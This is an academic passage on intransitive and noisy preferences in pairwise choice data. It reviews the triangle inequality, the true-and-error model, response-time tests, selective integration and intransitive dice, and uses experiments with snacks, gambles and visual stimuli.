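Navarro-Martinez and colleagues show how limited deliberation could make some pairs harder to judge than others. Their simulated rater randomly draws one of several utility functions, some more cautious than others. It calculates the sure amount each option is worth under that function and records the difference. It repeats this, updating the average difference, until a statistical test gives enough confidence that one option is better. The confidence required falls with every draw, because deliberating takes time the rater could spend on other things.

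In one simulation, this rater compares sure amounts with a gamble that pays 180 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. She picks a sure 30 over the gamble 52% of the time and a sure 33 over it 70% of the time. Since she always prefers 33 to 30, strong stochastic transitivity would require her to pick 33 over the gamble every time.

If she drew only one utility function per choice, she would pick the 33 59% of the time, and with unlimited draws she would always pick it. Her fluctuating attitude to risk therefore causes the violation, which persists because she stops drawing early. Unlimited draws would also rule out cycles, because her average differences add up. For example, if a is worth 2 more than b on average and b is worth 1 more than c, then a is worth 3 more than c.

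If a single rater violates strong stochastic transitivity, that is stronger evidence that the rater is bounded than randomness near ties is, because the Boltzmann-sampling and answer-flipping programs would violate it only by chance. But a program with no shortage of time or attention could also violate it, if it drew new weights for the attributes before each comparison. That program would always choose an option that was better on every attribute, and its answers would vary when there were tradeoffs.

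### Different tastes can look like difficulty

When labels from different raters are pooled, differences in taste can look like noise. Shuhua Si argues in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that this *rater heterogeneity* can also be mistaken for comparison difficulty.

Her main example comes from an experiment by John Clithero, in which 84% of people chose KitKat over M&M's, 58% chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks, and 61% chose KitKat over Fruit Snacks. On a single scale, the last figure should be at least 84%. An analyst might conclude that people find it hard to compare chocolate with fruit sweets. But four groups of people who never make an error would produce the same figures:

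| Share | Ranking, best first | KitKat over M&M's | M&M's over Fruit Snacks | KitKat over Fruit Snacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | yes | no | no |
| 16% | Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | no | no | no |
| 58% | KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | yes | yes | yes |
| 3% | KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | yes | no | yes |
| Total | | 84% | 58% | 61% |

Almost everyone who prefers fruit sweets to chocolate also prefers one chocolate to the other, and most of them favour KitKat over M&M's. Their votes add to KitKat's lead over M&M's, but they choose Fruit Snacks over KitKat.

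There is a simple test of whether differences in taste could be the whole explanation. Consider the statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a". Anyone with a consistent ranking agrees with one or two of them, since agreeing with all three or none would be a cycle. The average across any group must therefore satisfy the *triangle inequality*:

1 ≤ P(ab) + P(bc) + P(ca) ≤ 2.

The same bounds hold if people also make errors, provided each person's choice rates fit a single scale of their own. The table shows the test results for four sets of rates that Si discusses.

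| P(ab), P(bc), P(ac) | Sum | Could tastes alone explain it? | Could difficulty alone explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84, 0.58, 0.61 | 1.81 | yes | yes |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | 2.2 | no | yes |
| 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | 2 | yes | no |
| 0.65, 0.65, 0.1 | 2.2 | no | no |

Suppose raters choose a over b 90% of the time, b over c 90% of the time, and a over c 60% of the time. If everyone had a fixed ranking, at most 10% could put b above a and at most 10% could put c above b. At least 80% would then rank a above b above c, so a would beat c at least 80% of the time. The 60% rate must have another explanation, such as a rater who prefers a to c but finds the two very hard to compare.

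The rates 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 form a cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. It arises when three equal groups of raters rank the options a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Two thirds of the raters prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a, although no individual rater's preferences are cyclic. Comparison difficulty cannot explain this pattern, because it can move a rater's choices towards 50% but not past it. The rates in the last row require raters who differ in taste and also find some pairs harder than others.

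The moderate utility model cannot produce the rates 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 either, because the 0.6 violates moderate transitivity. When moderate transitivity holds, a beats c at least as often as the smaller of the other two rates, so the sum in the triangle inequality cannot exceed 2. A group whose members have different tastes can therefore reproduce any three choice rates that the model allows. Si finds by computation that this remains true for four and five options. The rates for the rectangles and the frogs also satisfy the inequality, with sums of 1.68 and 1.78. A group of inmates who each had a fixed bias towards certain shapes could have produced the rectangle results.

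### The snack and image data

Clithero's 31 subjects chose once between every pair of 17 snacks. Si also analyses a 2018 experiment by Prashnani and colleagues, who showed people two distorted versions of a picture and asked which looked more like the original. They collected 40 answers for each of 4,800 pairs. The table shows how often the pooled rates violate each condition in sets of three and five options.

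| Condition | Snacks, sets of 3 | Snacks, sets of 5 | Images, sets of 3 | Images, sets of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong stochastic transitivity | 41.8% | 99.0% | 29.8% | 92.6% |
| Moderate transitivity | 10.7% | 57.7% | 3.4% | 24.6% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 4.0% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 7.3% |
| Triangle inequality | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Differences in taste could account for all of the snack data and almost all of the image data. Si adds that few possible patterns of choice would fit this explanation. With five options, differences in taste can produce only 4.8% of all conceivable sets of choice rates, while the loosest model of comparison difficulty, which requires only weak stochastic transitivity, can produce 11.7%. She concludes that taste explains the data better than comparison difficulty does.

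That conclusion is too strong. The moderate utility model is stricter than either, allowing only 0.5% of sets of five, but it also fits the data less well. More importantly, the violation rates are not adjusted for sampling error. Even Kattner and Gast's painting data, which fitted Bradley-Terry and had 144 people per pair, violated strong stochastic transitivity in 18% of triads. With 31 people per pair, chance will produce more violations. One cycle in the snack data, among M&M's, Fruit Snacks and Reese's, rests on three majorities of 18 to 13. If people chose by tossing coins, a given snack in a pair would get at least 18 votes about 24% of the time.

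Another part of Clithero's experiment gives better evidence that tastes differed. He asked the same people ten times whether they preferred each snack to a 3 Musketeers bar. For Fruit Snacks and M&M's, 26 of the 31 gave the same answer every time. Nine always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, while six always had the opposite preferences. Memory may have made these answers more consistent, but it would not explain why people disagreed.

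Differences in taste less easily explain the results of an experiment by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer, which He and Natenzon describe. The researchers adjusted a risky lottery and a safer one for each of 21 students until the student was roughly indifferent between them. A third lottery was clearly better than the safer one. Students chose it over the safer one 95% of the time, but over the risky one only 78% of the time. If each student's choices fitted a single scale and the adjustment worked, the two rates should have been about equal for every student, and averaging over students with different tastes could not create the 17-point difference.

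### What pooled labels reveal about one rater

A violation of strong stochastic transitivity in pooled labels is weak evidence that any one rater is limited. For example, four programs that each applied their own fixed ranking without error would reproduce the KitKat figures exactly if they supplied labels in the same proportions as the four groups.

Pooled rates that violate the triangle inequality are more informative. For rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the sum is 2.2. This is an average across raters, and an individual rater's sum is at most 2 if their choices fit a single scale and at most 2.5 if they obey only weak stochastic transitivity. So if everyone obeys at least the weak form and judges all three pairs, at least 40% of the raters must make choices that do not fit a single scale. If everyone also finds the same pair hardest, Si's results imply that this pair must be a and c. But the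 rates do not show which raters are affected, and the image data suggest that such cases are rare.

We can learn much more from labels that identify the rater. If ten people each saw KitKat and Fruit Snacks twice and none reversed their choice, that would favour the four groups over independent choices at the pooled rate by a factor of more than 600, though memory of the first choice would weaken the evidence.

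Even one answer per pair from each person would help. People who chose independently at the pooled rates would give cyclic answers about these three snacks 23% of the time, while members of the four groups would never do so. Neither check is possible with the public version of the image data because it does not show which answers came from the same person.

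## Whether individual people have intransitive preferences or only noisy ones

If one person picks a over b, b over c and c over a, the cycle may reflect their preferences, or they may have made a mistake on one of the three pairs. The difference matters for working out where labels came from, because a program that scores each option and adds random error will produce cycles by accident but is unlikely to keep producing the same cycle when the same pairs are repeated.

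### How many cycles to expect by chance

A rater who tosses a coin for each of three pairs produces a cycle one time in four, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. Differences in value make cycles rarer. Suppose the rater follows the Bradley-Terry model and the scores of c, b and a are 0, 1 and 2. Then P(ab) and P(bc) are both 0.731, P(ac) is 0.881, and

P(cycle) = (0.731 × 0.731 × 0.119) + (0.269 × 0.269 × 0.881) = 12.7%.

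If the scores are 0, 2 and 4, the figure falls to 2.8%.

In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed measuring a judge's consistency by counting cycles, which they called circular triads. There is no need to inspect every triad. In a triad without a cycle, exactly one option beats both of the others, while in a cycle no option does. An option that wins w of its comparisons beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 triads. With n options, then,

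number of cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all the options.

If a judge compares five options and they win 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons, the judge has made 10 − 7 = 3 cycles. Kendall and Babington Smith divided the number of cycles by the largest number possible and subtracted the result from 1. Five options allow at most five cycles, so this judge scores 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Kattner and Gast's experiment used 20 paintings, which allow at most 330 cycles. The average participant made 39 cycles and would score 0.88, while someone choosing by coin toss would average 0.14.

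*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) shows that the number of three-option cycles in a person's preferences is a poor guide to how far she is from having a consistent ranking. Suppose she ranks 102 options, numbered 0 to 101, from lowest to highest, except for one reversed pair. If she prefers option 0 to option 2, she has one cycle. If she instead prefers option 0 to option 101, she has 100, one for each option in between.

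### Tversky's gambles

In 1969 Tversky tried to produce cycles with five gambles in which the chance of winning rose slightly as the prize fell slightly. Regenwetter and colleagues used 2007 prices in a replication, where the gambles ran from a 7-in-24 chance of $28.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $22.40. Each step lowered the prize by $1.40 and raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24. Tversky expected people to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize, but to take the better odds when comparing the first gamble with the last.

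Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles. Each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles, with other gambles in between so that they would not remember their earlier answers. He counted a person as preferring the gamble they chose more than half the time, which made his experiment a test of weak stochastic transitivity. Some participants' majority choices formed cycles, and he concluded that individuals can behave intransitively.

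But majorities also form cycles by chance when options are close. If three gambles are tied, the majorities over any odd number of choices between each pair will form a cycle a quarter of the time, so extra repetitions do not help. With five tied gambles, there are 1,024 possible sets of majorities and only 120 contain no cycle, so the person would show at least one cycle 88% of the time.

The standard chi-square test is not correct for weak stochastic transitivity, which puts limits on choice rates instead of giving them exact values. When the data break a limit, the best-fitting permitted rates lie on that limit, and the test statistic no longer follows the usual distribution. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data with the correct distribution in 1985 and found that only one of his violations remained statistically significant.

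Few researchers seem to have noticed the reanalysis. Regenwetter and colleagues found over 600 citations of Tversky's paper in the preceding 20 years and fewer than 25 of the reanalysis. They also counted 110 studies published after 1985 that still credited Tversky with demonstrating violations of transitivity or of rational choice more generally.

In 2005, however, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson used Bayesian methods to compare several models of the same data, and the results favored Tversky's conclusion. Regenwetter and colleagues object that the comparison included no model of people whose preferences are transitive but change from one choice to the next.

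### Preferences that change between choices

Their example is an academic who always meets a student at whichever of three places is closest to where she has just taught. From nearest to farthest, the order is alumni centre, library, coffee shop on Mondays; library, coffee shop, alumni centre on Wednesdays; and coffee shop, alumni centre, library on Fridays. She therefore chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time, as in Condorcet's cycle. She would count as intransitive under Tversky's criterion, although her ranking on any given day is transitive.

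The triangle inequality can test for this possibility if we treat one person's occasions like the different raters in a group. If a person has a consistent ranking on each occasion, their rates for a over b, b over c and c over a must add up to between 1 and 2. The academic's rates add up to exactly 2. A colleague who picks a over b 90% of the time, b over c 90% and a over c 70% would fail the test even though his majority choices form no cycle, because his rates add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1.

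The converse also holds for up to five options, so if every triad satisfies the inequality, some mixture of rankings will reproduce all the choice rates. Regenwetter and colleagues could therefore test whether changing preferences explained Tversky's data by checking 20 inequalities at once, this time with the correct distribution. Six of the eight participants broke at least one inequality, but only one participant's violations were clearly significant. Another broke six of the 20, but by such small margins that deviations as large would arise by chance 34% of the time.

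Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own version with 18 students, without screening anyone. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 for every pair in three sets of five gambles. Only two of the 54 resulting data sets violated the inequalities significantly. Tests at the 5% level would produce up to 2.7 false positives on average, so the researchers see no need to suppose that anyone had intransitive preferences.

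Both violations came from the same student, though, and each was significant at the 1% level. If nobody had intransitive preferences and the tests were independent, at most about 0.5% of such experiments would include a student with two results that extreme. Noticing this pattern only after seeing the data weakens the evidence, but it is still some reason to think this student really did have intransitive preferences.

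Counting cycles would not have identified this student. Regenwetter and colleagues grouped each student's answers into 20 rounds, each containing one answer per pair, and counted the cycles within rounds. Choosing by coin toss would produce 50 cycles on average. This student had 29 in one set of gambles and 46 in the other, while another student had 55 and passed the test. People can produce many cycles because they choose almost at random or because their ranking changes at random.

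The researchers checked whether their test could detect violations by simulating 1,000 sets of choice rates drawn at random from those that break the inequalities. The test rejected 76.6% of them. This suggests that it can detect people with very inconsistent rates, but it is little evidence that the test can detect someone who usually has a consistent ranking and occasionally has a cyclical preference.

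### Telling slips from changes of mind

The triangle inequality assumes that people never make mistakes. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, shows that because of this assumption, the test can fail people whose preferences are transitive and pass people whose preferences are intransitive. The colleague with rates of 90%, 90% and 70% might always prefer a to b and b to c, but choose wrongly 10% of the time on those two pairs and 30% of the time on a and c. He would then fail the test even though his ranking never changes. These error rates are plausible if a and c are especially hard to compare.

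The test can also miss real cycles. Suppose a person prefers a to b, b to c and c to a on a third of occasions, has the opposite preferences on another third, and ranks the options a, b, c on the rest. The two cycles cancel out, so she chooses a over b 2/3 of the time, b over c 2/3 of the time and c over a 1/3 of the time. These rates satisfy the triangle inequality and weak stochastic transitivity, even though her preferences are cyclical two thirds of the time.

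Birnbaum's *true-and-error model* estimates the rate of mistakes separately, using choices from people who see the same pair twice in a short session. It assumes that their real preferences stay the same within a session, so any reversal must be an error. If a person chooses against their real preference with probability e, they reverse with probability 2e(1 − e). A reversal rate of 18%, for example, implies an error rate of 10%. Differences between sessions may also reflect changes in those preferences.

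With three pairs, there are eight possible patterns of preference, two of them cyclical. Showing each pair twice gives 64 possible combinations of answers. Birnbaum fits the model to the frequencies of these combinations to estimate an error rate for each pair and the share of sessions in which the person had each pattern of preference. He then tests whether the model fits significantly worse with the shares of the two cyclical patterns set to zero.

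The test works because accidental cycles seldom repeat. Suppose someone ranks the options a, b, c and makes errors 10% of the time. She will choose a over b, b over c and c over a in 8.1% of rounds, but in both rounds of a session only 0.66% of the time. Someone who really has those cyclical preferences, with the same error rate, will show them in both rounds 53% of the time. The repeated cycle is therefore 81 times as likely under the cyclical preference as under the fixed ranking, and 34 times as likely as under coin-tossing.

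Birnbaum tried this on 24 students in April 2020, using four sets of three gambles that Butler and Pogrebna had designed to provoke cycles. The students saw every pair twice in each of 30 sessions. Birnbaum excluded two students who answered almost at random. Of the other 22, seven had cyclical preferences at least part of the time, according to tests at the 1% level. The estimated share of cyclical preferences for these seven ranged from 8% to 95%. The most common pattern was transitive for 20 of the 22, and cycles made up about 14% of preferences overall.

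One student's answers are especially hard to attribute to noise. In most of the first 21 sessions, the answers varied and usually contained no cycles. In the last eight sessions, all 192 answers fitted the same cycle. The order of the questions was random and each gamble appeared equally often in both positions, so mechanical clicking could not have produced this pattern. Picking whichever gamble paid more in two of its three equally likely outcomes would have produced it. Over the whole study, though, the student's choice rates satisfied the triangle inequality in all four sets, so these averages alone would not have revealed the cycle. In the first set, the rates were 45%, 100% and 33%, which add up to 1.78.

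The study also casts doubt on the assumption in Regenwetter and colleagues' statistics that a person draws a preference at random for every choice. Birnbaum (2011) had already objected to this assumption in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*. In the 2020 data, the students reversed their choices on 13.5% of repeated pairs within a session and 18.1% between sessions. For 21 of the 22 students, reversals became more common as the gap between sessions grew, and 14 showed evidence that their preferences had changed over time. If a preference lasts for a while, 20 answers contain less information about a person's average choice rates than 20 independent draws would.

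Birnbaum had also reported signs of this persistence in Regenwetter and colleagues' data. Cha and colleagues, including Regenwetter, disputed the analysis in 2013, and Birnbaum rejected their objections the same year.

The true-and-error model also has problems. The students finished all 30 sessions within two hours, so a session lasted about four minutes. In that time, someone could easily misread a gamble the same way twice, or remember an answer and repeat it. The model would count either as a real preference. It also fitted three of the 22 students poorly, including the one who settled into a cycle. Birnbaum and Quan simulated data that broke the model's assumptions and found that the test for transitivity still gave the right answer, though they could simulate only the kinds of failure they thought of.

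### Using response times

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) instead use response times in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*. Near-ties produce both slow choices and mistakes, so if cycles are mostly mistakes, at least one choice in a cycle should tend to be slow.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues checked this in two existing datasets. Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro had asked 60 people to choose between the two lotteries in each of 20 pairs, 48 times per pair. Kalenscher and colleagues had asked 30 people to choose between the two lotteries in each of ten pairs, 20 times per pair, while lying in a brain scanner. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues called a person's choice between two lotteries fast if their average response time for that pair was below their median for all choices.

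| | Davis-Stober and colleagues | Kalenscher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cycles on which people violated weak stochastic transitivity | 20.6% | 15.4% |
| Violations in which all the choices were fast | 54% | 90% |
| Violations that a formal test confirmed | 19% | 40% |

The fast cycles are suggestive, but people can also guess quickly. The formal test asks for more. Let V be how strongly a person favours a over b at a given moment. She picks a if V is positive and b if it is negative, and she chooses faster the further V is from zero. Picking a within a certain time therefore means that V was above some level s, while picking b within the same time means that V was below −s. The average of V is

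average V = ∫ [P(V > s) − P(V < −s)] ds, with s running from 0 to infinity.

Suppose that, for every possible deadline, she picks a before the deadline at least as often as b. The expression in brackets is then never negative, so on average she must favour a or be indifferent. This holds whatever the shape of the noise. If the same test shows that she favours b over c and c over a, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call the cycle a revealed violation of transitivity.

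The test is often inconclusive. Suppose a person picks a 60% of the time, but picks b more often than a when she chooses within a second. She may lean slightly towards a on most occasions and strongly towards b on the others, so her majority choice does not show which option she favours on average. The test determined the direction of preference for 57% of choices in the first dataset and 77% in the second. A cycle counts as confirmed only if the test determines the direction for every pair in it, so the unconfirmed violations (81% in the first dataset and 60% in the second) may be noise or real cycles.

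Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain the confirmed cycles. This holds only if stronger preferences always produce faster choices. Suppose the three places are evenly spaced in the daily ranking of the academic who meets her student at the nearest one. She favours the alumni centre over the library by a small margin on two days and the library by a large margin on the third. If she chooses faster when the margin is large, the test correctly gives no verdict. But if she answers equally quickly whatever the margin, she will have chosen the alumni centre more often than the library at every deadline. The same goes for the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, so the test would report a cycle even though her ranking is transitive every day. Much evidence shows that people choose faster when the difference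 is larger, but it does not establish that every person does so on every pair.

Sampling error is a more immediate concern. The proof treats choice rates and response times as known, but the researchers had to estimate them from a limited number of choices. Their worked example of a confirmed cycle is participant 27 in the Kalenscher experiment, who chose lottery A over B 13 times out of 20, B over C 18 times, and C over A 12 times. Someone tossing a coin would choose C over A at least 12 times out of 20 a quarter of the time. Response times add some information, but the cycle is no more certain than the least certain of its three preferences.

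In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* (2010), Kalenscher and colleagues used a numerical index to classify 18 of the 30 people in this experiment as intransitive. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) reclassified the same people in a commentary on that paper, by comparing how well several models explained each person's choice rates.

| Best explanation of the person's choices | People |
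|---|---|
| A transitive ranking that changes between choices | 6 |
| One transitive ranking with errors | 8 |
| A model that allows cycles | 7 |
| Not enough evidence to decide | 9 |

Even the seven are not all clear cases, because the models in the third row allow cycles without requiring them. For one of the seven, a model of changing transitive rankings also fitted much better than a model with no constraints.

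Participant 27 is among the six people in the first row. If both papers number participants the same way, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues present this person's cycle as genuine, while Brown and colleagues explain the same person's choice rates by changes in a transitive ranking. The rates in the cycle add up to 2.15, which violates the triangle inequality, but by less than one standard error. The evidence for a real cycle is therefore mainly the response times.

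Alós-Ferrer and colleagues first circulated their paper in 2022. By September 2026 it did not seem to have appeared in a journal or received a published reply.

### How common cyclical preferences are

The studies that found the highest rates of cycles mostly used gambles chosen to provoke cycles. Birnbaum, for example, picked the four sets that had produced the most cycles for Butler and Pogrebna. In a later experiment, 220 people judged each problem four times, and Birnbaum reports in *Dominance and transitivity* that about 3% of preferences violated transitivity. His earlier studies with Gutierrez and with Bahra tested more than 1,500 people in total and found very few who violated it systematically.

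Estimates based on majority choices tend to be higher. Ranyard and colleagues (2020) reviewed seven studies with gambles like Tversky's and concluded that about 30% of the 129 participants seemed to violate weak stochastic transitivity in the way their model predicted. Birnbaum replies that some of these people may have switched between transitive rankings, and that others who showed no violation may have had hidden cycles. He recommends re-examining the individual answers. Results also vary with the kind of choice. In a study of repeated choices between payments at different times, violations of even strong stochastic transitivity were rare. Scholten (2017) responds to that study in *Thoughts on Analyses of Intransitive Intertemporal Preference*.

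Percentages of cycles can make intransitivity look more common than it is. Suppose someone ranks five lotteries consistently, except that she prefers the worst to the best. That one reversal creates seven cycles: three with three lotteries, three with four and one with all five. The 15% and 21% of possible cycles that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report are therefore not the percentage of pairs on which people had the wrong preference, or the percentage of people who had cyclical preferences.

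Regenwetter and colleagues ask for proof of intransitivity beyond reasonable doubt, which majority cycles do not provide. Their results show that most people's choices can be explained without cyclical preferences. But their test would also find the student's 192 cyclical answers in a row consistent with transitive preferences, so it cannot show that cyclical preferences are absent. Birnbaum's evidence is stronger because it includes the same cycle appearing repeatedly within minutes, which neither independent errors nor occasional changes of ranking would produce.

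The two methods agree in at least one experiment. Müller-Trede and colleagues asked 22 people to choose between options with unfamiliar attributes or missing information, and found that five violated the triangle inequality. Müller-Trede later reanalysed the answers with the true-and-error model and identified the same five people as having cyclical preferences. The evidence about those five therefore does not depend on whether their choices varied because of errors or changes of mind.

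## What produces cycles: limited processing and exact rules

Some people repeat the same cycle too reliably for random mistakes to explain it, so the cycle must have a systematic cause. That cause could be a shortcut taken by someone with limited processing, or a rule that a program could apply just as well.

### Discounting the losing value

Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, trace cycles to the way people add up what they know about two options. In their model, *selective integration*, someone choosing between two holidays considers one attribute at a time, such as the weather or the cost:

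1. She judges how good each holiday is on that attribute, with some random error (early noise).
2. She counts the better value in full and multiplies the worse one by 1 − w, where w lies between 0 and 1.
3. She adds the results to a running total for each holiday. More random error (late noise) enters at this stage, and part of the earlier total leaks away, so the latest attribute counts most.
4. After the last attribute, she picks the holiday with the higher total.

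If w is 0, she simply adds up the values. If w is higher, a value also counts for more when it beats its rival. Suppose three holidays have these scores:

| Attribute | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Low cost | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Culture | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Total | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Holiday a beats b on weather and cost but loses on culture. With w = 0.5, a scores 20 + 15 + 5 = 40 and b scores 7.5 + 5 + 20 = 32.5. The same scores recur in a different order in the comparisons of b with c and c with a, so b beats c and c beats a by the same margin. Without noise or leakage, anyone with w above 0 will make these cyclic choices every time. If late noise has a standard deviation of 10 at each step, a rater with w = 0.5 will make each choice in the cycle 62% of the time.

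Tsetsos and colleagues tested the idea with bars on a screen. In their first experiment, 28 people watched two streams of nine bars side by side, at 400 milliseconds per pair, and picked the stream with the greater average height. In some trials the averages were equal, but one stream had the taller bar in six of the nine pairs. The researchers built these streams in threes, with the same circular pattern as the holidays. People chose the stream that had the taller bar more often at rates of 0.61, 0.63 and 0.62 around the cycle. Changing but transitive rankings could also produce these rates.

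Counting wins would also explain this preference, but it would not explain why people were 23 percentage points more accurate when the taller stream was the more variable one than when it was the less variable one. Selective integration predicts this bias towards variable options. For example, with w = 0.5, which halves the lower value in each comparison, an option with values of 20 and 10 totals 25, while a rival with two values of 15 totals 22.5. Each option wins once, so a rater who counted wins would be indifferent.

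In the first experiment, people saw each set of three streams only once, so the results could not establish whether anyone had a stable cycle. In the fourth, 21 people chose between imaginary job candidates whose intelligence, motivation and experience were shown as bars. Each person saw the same three equally good candidates throughout and chose between each pair up to 162 times. Eleven people significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, and three of these also violated the triangle inequality. In the clearest case, a person chose a over b 80% of the time, b over c 81% and c over a 82%.

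One of the 11 people had the opposite cycle. Tsetsos and colleagues suggest that this person responded to large differences and ignored small ones, a pattern their model does not allow for.

Leakage could produce a similar pattern without any discounting. The order of the attributes varied at random, so the candidate who won more often had a two-in-three chance of winning on the last attribute, which leakage makes count most. On any one trial, such a rater would rank the candidates transitively. But when the researchers simulated raters with leakage and no discounting, using the noise estimated for each participant, the choice rates stayed close to 50%.

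### Why a noisy rater might discount

Discounting can lead a rater to choose the option with the lower total score. Suppose holiday b scored 4 more on every attribute, giving it a total of 57 against 45 for holiday a. Holiday a would still score higher on weather and cost, and a noise-free rater with w = 0.6 would still choose it.

Two of the experiments count against a shortage of time or information as the reason people accept this drawback. Both measured how much better people did when the taller stream also won more often. Slowing the bars to one pair per second left this effect about the same, and lengthening the streams from six pairs to 12 made it larger. If people discounted because they were rushed or short of information, the effect should have shrunk.

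Tsetsos and colleagues argue that discounting instead protects a decision from late noise. One of their simulations draws 12 pairs of values from two options with averages of 100 and 95, with a standard deviation of 10. The chance of picking the better option works out at roughly:

| | No late noise | Late noise with a standard deviation of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds everything (w = 0) | 89% | 75% |
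| Halves each losing value (w = 0.5) | 86% | 84% |

Halving the losing value widens the gap on each pair by about 50 but leaves the late noise unchanged. The better option wins most pairs, so the wider gaps usually favour it. Without late noise, halving the losing value only loses information.

Amplifying both values equally would also reduce the effect of the noise without distorting the comparison. The researchers assume that the brain cannot amplify them without limit because neural activity uses energy.

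In all four experiments, people with more late noise also discounted more, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.81. Both estimates came from fitting the same model to the same choices, which could have created an artificial correlation. However, when the researchers fitted the model to simulated choices in which noise and discounting were unrelated, the correlation was only 0.03. This supports their account, although it does not show that noise causes people to discount.

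Tsetsos and colleagues present their results as evidence against the view that people choose irrationally because they lack the capacity for effortful thought. But their account still depends on a limit, because a rater who could add without error would have no reason to discount. The theory explains why a noisy rater might adopt the rule, but a rater without noise could use it too. For example, a program that ran the model's four steps with w = 0.5 and no noise would produce the cycle every time.

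### Ignoring small differences

The rule behind Tversky's gambles, which he called a *lexicographic semiorder*, saves effort in a different way. The rater compares two options on the most important attribute and decides on that attribute alone if the difference exceeds a threshold. If not, she moves on to the next attribute.

With Regenwetter and colleagues' five gambles, a rater who compares the chances of winning first, and decides by them only if they differ by more than 3 in 24, will produce the cycle that Tversky expected. The chances differ by 1 in 24 between neighbouring gambles, so she takes the bigger prize, but by 4 in 24 between the first and last, so she takes the gamble with the better chance.

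She never has to weigh chances against prizes, and when the chances differ enough she doesn't need to look at the prizes at all. This makes choosing easier, but the average payout rises from $8.17 for the first gamble to $10.27 for the last, so her rule picks the gamble with the lower average payout in nine of the ten pairs.

The threshold could exist because she cannot see small differences or because she chooses to ignore them. A program could apply the same threshold exactly. The cycle arises because the threshold applies to the difference within each pair. A program that instead rounded each gamble's chance before comparing would give every gamble a fixed place in a ranking, and so would never cycle.

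Few people seem to follow this rule consistently. Birnbaum and Gutierrez looked specifically for the cycles it predicts and found very few systematic ones.

### Preferring the likelier winner

Some rules produce cycles even though they involve no thresholds or discounting and use all the relevant information. Consider three dice with three equally likely faces each: {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}. All three average 5. For each pair, there are nine equally likely combinations of faces:

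| Pair | Winning combinations for the first die | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| {2, 4, 9} against {1, 6, 8} | 1 + 1 + 3 | 5/9 |
| {1, 6, 8} against {3, 5, 7} | 0 + 2 + 3 | 5/9 |
| {3, 5, 7} against {2, 4, 9} | 1 + 2 + 2 | 5/9 |

A program told to prefer whichever die is more likely to win will choose the first die over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first. It will make the same choices every time because it calculates the chances exactly. Its stated objective is a rule for comparing pairs, and no set of scores for the dice could reproduce its choices.

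A program that instead rolled both dice and picked the higher number would make each choice in the cycle 56% of the time. Its rates would add up to 1.67, well within the triangle inequality. The same dice can therefore produce either a perfectly consistent cycle or choices that look like noise.

Steinhaus and Trybula described this paradox in 1959. They proved that the smallest of the three winning chances can be as high as 61.8%. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) gives an example in which someone has good reason to follow the rule. A fund manager promises a reward to whichever broker's portfolio earns more over the year. Portfolio A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise. B always pays $3 million, and C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise.

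A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A five times in nine. A broker who inferred from the first two results that A is better than C, and so chose A over C, would win only four times in nine. Cyclical choices give the broker the best chance of the reward in each pair, so they are not evidence of a mistake.

### Lotteries built to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna used the paradox to design lotteries that might produce cycles even in people with no incentive to pick the likelier winner. They gave 100 students at the University of Warwick 11 sets of three lotteries, and each lottery had three equally likely prizes. The students chose between each pair of lotteries in a set, ranked all three, and later repeated the choices. Each student then received the outcome of one randomly selected question.

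Outside the control set, 26.5% of the students' answers to the three pairs in a set formed a cycle, compared with 6% in the control set. Random choice would produce cycles 25% of the time, so the first figure means little on its own. The repeated choices are more informative. Students gave the same three answers both times in 366 of 1,000 cases, and 117 of these were cycles. Random choice would have produced about 125 matches, including about 31 repeated cycles.

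The more consistent students had more cycles. The 51 who reversed the fewest choices averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, compared with 4.6 for the other 49. If the cycles were mostly mistakes, the less consistent group should have had more.

One set produced cycles 59% of the time. Its prizes, in pounds, were:

- X: 15, 15 or 3
- Y: 10, 10 or 10
- Z: 27, 5 or 5

Neither random error nor independent changes of ranking can explain this figure. Someone who drew a new transitive ranking for each choice would produce cycles at most one time in three, and would reach that maximum when each choice in the cycle had a probability of 2/3.

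But the students mostly cycled in the direction opposite to the one the likelier-winner rule predicts. The rule favours X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. The students chose Y over X 71.5% of the time, Z over Y 64.5% and X over Z 73%. Across the ten sets, these reversed cycles outnumbered the predicted ones by 19 to 7.
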